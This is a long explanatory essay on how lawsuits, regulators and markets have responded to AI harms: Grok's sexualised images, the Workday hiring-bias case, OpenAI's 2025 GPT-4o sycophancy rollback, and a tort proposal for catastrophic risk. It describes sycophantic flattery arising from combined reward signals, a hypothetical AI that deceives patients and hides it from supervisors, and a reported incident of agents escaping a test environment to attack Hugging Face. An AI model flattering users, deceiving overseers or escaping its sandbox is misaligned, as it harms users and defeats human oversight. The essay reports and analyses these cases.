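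The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The Commission's earlier investigation of X took two years to produce a €120 million fine for other violations.

| Case | Started | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's investigation of X | 12 January | Open |
| California attorney general's investigation | 14 January | No announced outcome |
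| St. Clair v. xAI | 15 January | No known judgment |
| Four plaintiffs' proposed class action | 23 January | Continuing in California |
| European Commission's investigation of X | 26 January | Open |
| Offlimits v. xAI and X | February | Injunction since 26 March |
| Three Tennessee teenagers' proposed class action | 16 March | No known judgment |
| Jess Asato v. xAI | July | No known ruling |

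Asato, a British member of parliament, wants the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The city of Baltimore has also sued. In August, another proposed class action alleged that xAI had used abusive images to train Grok (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

Legislators have also passed rules aimed at the image generators. A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August bans apps and websites that let users make such images, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI sued to stop the law, with support from the US Justice Department, but a federal judge refused to block it in September (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)). A European Union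 ban on "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

### Rules that came before the images

Regulators reacted quickly, but the rules already in force had not prevented the harm. European law required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. Shavell's case for regulation depends on an agency that sets a standard and checks compliance beforehand, but X wrote its own assessments and chose what to include.

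X is also an unusual company to generalise from. Musk reacted to the first complaints by posting pictures of himself in a bikini, according to Lawfare. On the day of the second restriction, he invited users to try to break Grok's image moderation. In July, xAI sued one of its own users over abusive images (Techdirt, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026). A company this hostile to critics may move only when a government threatens to block it or take a share of its revenue, so the case may exaggerate how much more regulators can achieve than plaintiffs. OpenAI, under the same American law, required consent from living people from the day it released Sora.

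The images were also unusually easy for officials to act on, because many countries had already made them illegal and Grok published them where anyone could count them. One of the four plaintiffs in California alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child. She learned of his arrest on 26 February. But those pictures never appeared on X, so no count of public posts could have included them.

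## Biased hiring software: many small losses joined in one suit

Grok posted many of its sexualised images in public, where the women shown could find them. A job applicant screened out by software usually gets a short rejection email or no answer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, nevertheless sued Workday in 2023 over the recruiting software it sells to employers. More than 15,000 people have since joined his claim of age discrimination, but Workday does not appear to have announced any change to its software in response to the suit.

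### Why one rejected applicant rarely sues

An audit by New York's state comptroller, summarised by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), found that applicants often do not know that AI tools are screening them. Even those who know can learn little from one rejection, because most applications fail for ordinary reasons. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 13 applications for each offer.

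A long run of refusals is better evidence, but still ambiguous. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday and got none of them. If each application had the average 7.6% chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of 100 refusals in a row would be

(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04%

But if a million people each sent 100 applications, about 370 people would fail every time by chance alone. Someone who applies for unsuitable jobs also has a lower than average chance of success.

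The loss is usually too small to pay a lawyer. Suppose that software passes 500 of 1,000 applicants under 40 to a recruiter, but only 350 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants over 40. It rejects 650 older people. At the younger group's rate it would have rejected 500, so 150 of them lost their chance because of the gap, and nobody can tell which 150. If getting past the software is worth $1,000 on average, each of the 650 has lost an expected

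150/650 × $1,000 ≈ $231

Together they have lost $150,000 at this one employer, and thousands of other employers may use the same software.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

An employer can break US discrimination law without intending to discriminate. If a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than another, as when a height requirement excludes more women than men, lawyers call the effect disparate impact. Plaintiffs have to show a significant disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it. The employer can still win if it had a good enough reason for the practice.

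A common first check is the four-fifths rule, which compares the groups' selection rates. In the example, the ratio is

(350/1,000) ÷ (500/1,000) = 0.70

US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues stress in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test. The rule works badly with small numbers of applicants. If the software passed 10 of 20 younger applicants and 7 of 20 older ones, the ratio would also be 0.70, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

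Statistics like these require data on many applicants, so a disparate impact claim suits a group much better than it suits one person.

### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley sued on 21 February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. On 12 July she allowed the disparate impact claims to continue and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

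The July ruling established that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. Lin reasoned that Workday's customers had allegedly handed over part of their hiring to its software, including rejecting some applicants. If the software only applied a cut-off the employer had chosen, Workday would be no more responsible than a spreadsheet maker. Mobley had received some rejections outside business hours and within an hour of applying, which made it plausible that no person had read those applications. The ruling also made a group claim far more practical, because applicants could sue one vendor instead of hundreds of employers.

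On 16 May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age claim. Anyone aged 40 or over could qualify if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them since 24 September 2020 and had not recommended them. This is a collective action, which people have to join individually, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who does not opt out. Mobley only had to clear a "low bar" at this stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

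Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be able to file claims. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, replied that even if discrimination had been widespread, that was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case. She also took a generous view of standing. Applicants who want an injunction need to show only that the software denied them an equal chance to compete and that they intend to apply through Workday again. They don't have to prove they were qualified, although this could matter for damages.

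In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people screened by HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. More than 15,000 joined, which is about 0.15% of those eligible even if there were only 10 million. In the Anthropic settlement, owners claimed over 90% of the books, but they had a definite payment to collect.

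A higher court could also reject the age claim. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have read the law that way in other cases, HR Dive reports. Lin rejected the argument, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes that would also cover race, sex and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. If she did, its 15,000 members would have to sue separately, and the cost would deter most of them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, just over four years after Mobley sued.

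### Workday's defence

Workday says it only supplies the software and made none of the disputed hiring decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says customers choose which features to switch on, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also argues that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, so a court cannot judge them as a single practice.

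A score can harm applicants even when recruiters are free to ignore it. Workday's Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. A recruiter with 500 applications may read only those rated strong. Lin accepted in 2025 that software can take part in a decision without making the final one. She noted that Workday's website had advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations".

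The plaintiffs may have more trouble proving that the software caused their rejections. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data exchanged in the case contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Lin had expected that graduation years could often be used in place of ages.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. We can learn little from that comparison, because most applications fail at any employer. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced with the feature on and with it off. Workday and its customers have the records needed for this test.

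If employers also blame the software, an applicant may find that nobody accepts responsibility. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### What Workday changed

Workday has published some test results, but there is no public sign that it changed how its software scores people. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* presents an outside firm's analysis of Spotlight, a disputed feature that grades applicants from A to D. The firm, Secretariat, found no evidence of disparate impact. It finished its work on 20 March 2026, 1,123 days after Mobley sued.

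The analysis covered only people who applied to work at Workday itself, in the New York City area, over six months. It was limited to the five job profiles with the most applications, and it examined gender and race but not age or disability. Workday cautions that results may differ for other employers. The analysis therefore provides almost no evidence on the age claim that 15,000 people have joined.

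Outsiders would struggle to check more than this. An independent test would mean running thousands of matched résumés through the software, which would probably require an employer's cooperation. Workday may have improved its models without announcing it, but applicants have no way to know. The lawsuit has at least forced the company to disclose some data to the plaintiffs' lawyers.

### Identical résumés under different names

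Researchers can test general-purpose language models much more easily. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created four pairs of fictional candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers asked each of 14 models to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting each candidate to a phone screen, so the test measured invitations rather than rankings.

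Only pairs with different answers reveal a gap. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose just the White candidate in 953 pairs and just the Black candidate in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

Human employers showed a gap of the same size in a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications. None of the newer models significantly favoured White names, and most of them significantly favoured Black names. The table shows seven of the models. A positive figure means the model favoured White or male candidates.

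| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

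The race gap for Claude 3 Haiku and both gaps for GPT-5.4-mini are small enough to be chance.

The four-fifths rule would not flag the bias in GPT-3.5-turbo, which approved about 92% of White candidates and 90% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku was much more selective, approving about 28% of women and 22% of men. Its ratio of about 0.79 is just below the rule's 0.8 threshold, so it would fail the check, to the disadvantage of men.

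In this test, the old bias against Black and female candidates has disappeared, but GLM-5.1 favoured Black names by almost as much as GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured White ones. The evidence for a trend is thin, because it rests on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues think the change came from the training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. Mobley's suit probably didn't cause it, since it was against Workday and not the developers of these models.

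Which gender a model favors can depend on the question it is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each written in twelve versions with the same qualifications but different names, pronouns and other signs of gender and ethnicity. All five models gave men higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Acting as a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries $899 higher for men than for women, although it had invited more women to a phone screen in the other study.

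Some of that gap came from wording, because the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic". The name, title and pronouns alone explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap where the researchers could detect their effect. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, in which simple instructions to avoid bias failed once the prompts included realistic context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points.

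Neither study tested age, the basis of the largest group claim against Workday. The studies also do not show how Workday's software behaves, since it may work quite differently from a chatbot that answers yes or no.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has tried to make employers check their hiring software without waiting for a lawsuit. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish selection rates and impact ratios, the figures used in the four-fifths rule, by sex, race and combinations of the two. They must also tell applicants about the tools. However, the law sets no minimum ratio, and the audits need not cover age or disability.

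Workday tried to weaken these requirements before they took effect. In its *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023), sent 29 days before Mobley sued, Workday asked the city to allow in-house auditors, drop the combined categories, and have employers publish a short statement instead of the figures. It argued that readers could misinterpret raw numbers and that employers might respond by choosing less candid tests. The city kept all three requirements.

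Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Some reports were of almost no use as evidence. One type of test used random numbers as applicants' scores, so its results had nothing to do with the tool.

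Missing data made even the better audits hard to interpret, since 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be

(40/150) ÷ (50/100) ≈ 0.53

Under worst-case assumptions about the missing applicants, 70% of the ratios in the audits could be below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the others, the share would be 28%.

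The small number of audits does not prove that employers are breaking New York City's law on AI in hiring. The law applies only when a tool plays the predominant role in a decision, so an employer can avoid it by having people play that role, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains. Wright and colleagues found only 13 distinct audit reports. They called this result "null compliance" in *Null Compliance* (2024) because outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has published no report is exempt or breaking the law. Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, said employers have "almost unlimited discretion" to decide whether the law covers them, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

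HiredScore says that the law does not cover Spotlight, but that it audits its systems anyway. The accounting firm PwC published an audit that an outside body completed in May 2026, but reserved the right in its *Independent Bias Audit* to argue that it did not have to publish one. Both positions resemble Workday's defence in court because they depend on how much of the decision the software makes.

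The city has also enforced the law poorly. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place, according to Employsome.

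Poor detection makes the penalties much less of a threat. An employer can owe up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a year. If the city catches one violation in 17, the expected penalty is about

$547,500 / 17 ≈ $32,000

and that assumes the city imposes the maximum whenever it finds a violation. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report.

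The law affected some employers even without enforcement. By September 2024 the city had taken no enforcement action, but some companies had stopped using automated hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That is a bigger change than any Workday is known to have made in response to Mobley's suit. But people can discriminate too, and an employer that returns to manual screening does not have to publish an audit.

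State legislators have proposed closing the loophole and letting applicants sue employers, developers and vendors directly. Older applicants would still need statistics to prove disparate impact, but Local Law 144 does not require employers to collect anyone's age.

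## A fault fixed in days with no plaintiff: the flattering GPT-4o update

Workday had announced no change to its software more than three years after Derek Mobley sued. OpenAI, by contrast, withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within four days in April 2025, although nobody had sued over it. The update had made the chatbot flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user even when the user is wrong or in danger. The episode is the strongest counterexample to the idea that plaintiffs decide which faults companies fix first. But OpenAI removed only the flattery that the update had added. GPT-4o was still sycophantic, though less so, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

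### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality" but admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise. Users posted screenshots over the weekend. Fortune described one in which GPT-4o encouraged a person who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that another user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

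Late on Sunday OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, a process that took about 24 hours. The new prompt was a stopgap, because a system prompt changes a model's answers less than further training does.

### How the reward signals combined

OpenAI explained the fault on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. During one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, and software rates them using several reward signals. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

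The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to the signals, but invented numbers can show how harmless changes combine into a harmful one. Suppose that a user shares a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the main signal, an answer's total score is

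w × main signal + (1 − w) × user feedback

| Weight on the main signal | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If two changes each lower a starting weight of 0.8 by 0.1, engineers who test either one alone will find that the frank answer still scores higher, but both changes together make training favour flattery.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Memory may have made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

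### What the tests missed and the testers noticed

OpenAI's written rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could stop an OpenAI release focused mostly on malicious users rather than ordinary users who enjoy compliments.

The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. A test of what users like cannot easily detect a fault they like, at least at first. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

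Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal review. OpenAI trusted the trial users over its own experts. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this the biggest mistake.

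OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to describe known limitations when it announced updates. It also considered an early trial for volunteers. Unlike restoring an old model, these rules could prevent later faults. But OpenAI can drop them whenever it likes, whereas the music publishers can ask a judge to enforce Anthropic's promise on lyrics.

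### Why OpenAI could act so fast

Anyone using ChatGPT could notice the flattery and prove it with a single screenshot. Rejected job applicants, by contrast, would need statistics on thousands of other people to prove bias. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, who could complain within minutes and easily switch to a rival chatbot.

The economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses "voice" and "exit". OpenAI probably reacted to voice, since its own trial had shown people coming back more often and it had little time to measure whether users were leaving. The most vocal users hated the update, and their jokes embarrassed OpenAI, which had just advertised the model's better personality. Their complaints were still more threatening because users could leave.

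The repair was also unusually easy. OpenAI had an older version ready, so it did not have to design a filter or train a new model before acting. Going back to that version removed the update's improvements, but only until OpenAI built a better update.

Legal risk is a poor explanation for a decision OpenAI made over a weekend. A user who is told that a soggy cereal cafe has potential has no loss to sue over, and the first wrongful-death suit against the company did not come until August. Fear of lawsuits may still have played some part, since Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI six months before that decision and OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could endanger users' mental health.

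### The flattery that remained

The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates, including this one, were too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI had warnings before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The two reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. We cannot tell from this count how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, but some of these people used it for many hours a day in the months after the rollback. Adam Raine, whose parents later sued over his death, died two weeks before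 the April update, so it cannot have contributed.

OpenAI addressed the lasting fault by training a new model, GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025. It rated answers for sycophancy and used the ratings as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for subscribers.

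OpenAI designed these measurements itself, and a model trained to improve a score tends to do well on similar ones. But an outside test by Kirgis and colleagues points in the same direction. They had a language model play the user in 20-turn conversations and rated overt praise and sycophancy on a scale with a maximum of 3. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that the average in ChatGPT was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

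| Fault | Fix | Days after 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra flattery from the April update | New system prompt | 2 |
| Extra flattery from the April update | Return to the March version | 4 |
| GPT-4o's remaining sycophancy | GPT-5 as the new default | 104 |
| GPT-4o's remaining sycophancy, for subscribers who kept it | Removal from ChatGPT | 294 |

Retraining a model takes longer than restoring an old file, so motivation doesn't fully explain the difference between 4 and 104 days. But retraining time doesn't explain the last 190 days, because OpenAI already had a less sycophantic model and brought the old one back anyway.

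### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users when it launched GPT-5 in August. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. Public complaints had also led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o in April, but the version it restored in August was still much more sycophantic than GPT-5.

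*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign's first days. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user who worked in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". A student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others objected mainly to losing a choice they had paid for. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot show what most users wanted.

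A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,400 posts by theme. Experiences with GPT-4o made up 15% of them, and users' rights and AI governance almost 10%. Users wanted a model that felt warm and creative. In GPT-4o those qualities came with a strong tendency to agree, though few people would campaign for "more sycophancy" by name.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company later gave users controls over ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

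On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now had more personality. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could mean as many as 800,000 people. The percentage may also understate the model's popularity, because free users could not select it. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

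Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026) reports that some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors. Others began to build their own substitutes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026). The campaign's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". This time OpenAI did not give in. It had fewer customers to lose than in August, and several families were by then suing over deaths they blamed on GPT-4o. The model was still the most sycophantic that OpenAI offered, according to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026). Developers could still use it through OpenAI's API.

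### How sycophantic models were in 2026

Klem and Peters tested four chatbots with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. In 1,000 of the posts, other Reddit users had decided the writer was at fault. The researchers checked whether each chatbot endorsed the writer's feelings or behaviour, softened its criticism, or accepted the writer's version of events. They also described 1,000 other conflicts from both sides and counted how often a chatbot told both people they were not at fault. The table combines the four measures.

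| Chatbot | Sycophantic answers in the consumer app | Through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Three of the four were more sycophantic in the public app than in the interface most researchers test. The definition of sycophancy is broad enough to include softened criticism, which can simply be tact. GPT-4o also graded three of the four measures, a questionable choice for a model known for flattery, although people checked a sample of its decisions.

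In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 messages about decisions to 102 models from 17 companies, including several models that were current in September 2026. Each message stated which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024. GPT-5's large improvement on OpenAI's score therefore does not mean that models in general have stopped taking the user's side.

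### When users enjoy the fault, or someone else pays for it

Market pressure was enough to get the April 2025 update fixed without a plaintiff because users disliked the flattery they saw. They object much less to ordinary sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same OpenAI model different instructions and challenged its answers to factual questions. A version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for a strongly flattering version. Nearly 400 people then each used one of the versions to discuss politics or improve an email. The accurate version was rated less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

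But extra flattery got no better ratings than the default. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable. Companies may therefore have settled near the level of flattery that users like best, which would explain why customers punished the April update but tolerated the version before it.

The level of sycophancy users like is not necessarily very harmful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with 1,500 people, advice from an ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The chatbot flattered them but also supplied useful information. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, this benefit almost disappeared. However, most of the tasks were economic decisions, such as dividing money or forecasting the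 stock market.

Advice about a quarrel also affects someone outside the conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or lawbreaking. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. It also increased their trust in the chatbot, according to the study's 2025 preprint. If a man asks ChatGPT about a fight with his sister and decides not to apologise, he may be happy with the service. His sister can't cancel his subscription, and she probably doesn't know he consulted a chatbot.

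## Catastrophic risk: suing before the harm has happened

If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would never have used it. Courts compensate death and injury more readily than other losses, so the victims should have strong claims, but only after the disaster. Until then, nobody has a loss to sue over. The US Supreme Court has refused damages to people falsely labeled as terrorists when the labels had created only a risk of harm.

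A company that caused a catastrophe probably could not pay for the harm afterward. US agencies value each life saved at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so ten million deaths would amount to a loss of more than $100 trillion, far more than any company is worth. Shavell showed that a company that can lose only what it owns has too little reason to guard against larger losses. After the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, no court would exist to hear a claim.

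### Punitive damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay earlier, while they still can. If a system caused a small harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would order the company to compensate the victims and to pay punitive damages for the much larger risk it had run. Weil calls that larger risk uninsurable because no company or insurer could cover the loss.

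In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug badly injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

Compensation: 100 × $100,000 = **$10 million**

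Uninsurable risk: 0.002 × $1 trillion = **$2 billion**

Each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Suppose better testing would have cost $300 million and prevented both dangers. A company that expected the injuries but only had to compensate the patients would save $290 million by skipping the tests. If it also had to pay punitive damages, it would owe $2.01 billion, so it would do the tests.

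The result changes if small accidents are rare. If only one such deployment in ten injures anybody before a catastrophe, the company expects to pay

0.1 × $2.01 billion = $201 million

and skips the tests again. A court could multiply the punitive damages by ten to correct for this, but the company might then be unable to pay. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if companies can be confident that small incidents, or "warning shots", are very unlikely.

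US law also makes awards of this size difficult. Courts normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil expects that few plaintiffs could prove either against an AI developer. In his example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. The Supreme Court threw out an award of 145 times the compensation in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) and wrote that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. At nine times, the company in the example would owe $90 million in punitive damages, or 4.5% of the risk it ran. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the case, who would include nearly everyone a catastrophe might kill. Legislators could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not these constitutional limits.

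The 0.2% estimate is another weak point. If one expert put the chance at 0.02% and another at 2%, the award could range from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate when they decide how strict to make a rule. A jury would at least make it after seeing how the system had failed.

An incident in July 2026 resembles the near misses Weil has in mind. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. The cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems is probably small for a company of OpenAI's size. Under Weil's rule, a jury could also consider what hundreds of such agents might have done to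 a hospital network.

### Removing the warnings but not the danger

A company that feared these awards might prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. In the clinical trial example, it could spend $1 million on a rule that stops the system from recruiting patients. The rule would save the company $2.01 billion in damages, but the system would be as deceptive as before, and the company would have lost a warning of the problem. OpenAI's block on Brian Hood's name was a similar patch, since ChatGPT could still falsely accuse other people of crimes.

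Weil concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do little to prevent catastrophic ones, although he sees no strong reason to expect this. He would make the award depend on how much the cheapest way to reduce the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If reducing the small harm by 10% in this way would also have reduced the catastrophic risk by 10%, the company might owe the full $2 billion. If it would have reduced the catastrophic risk by only 1%, the company might owe $200 million, and if it would not have reduced that risk at all, the company might owe nothing.

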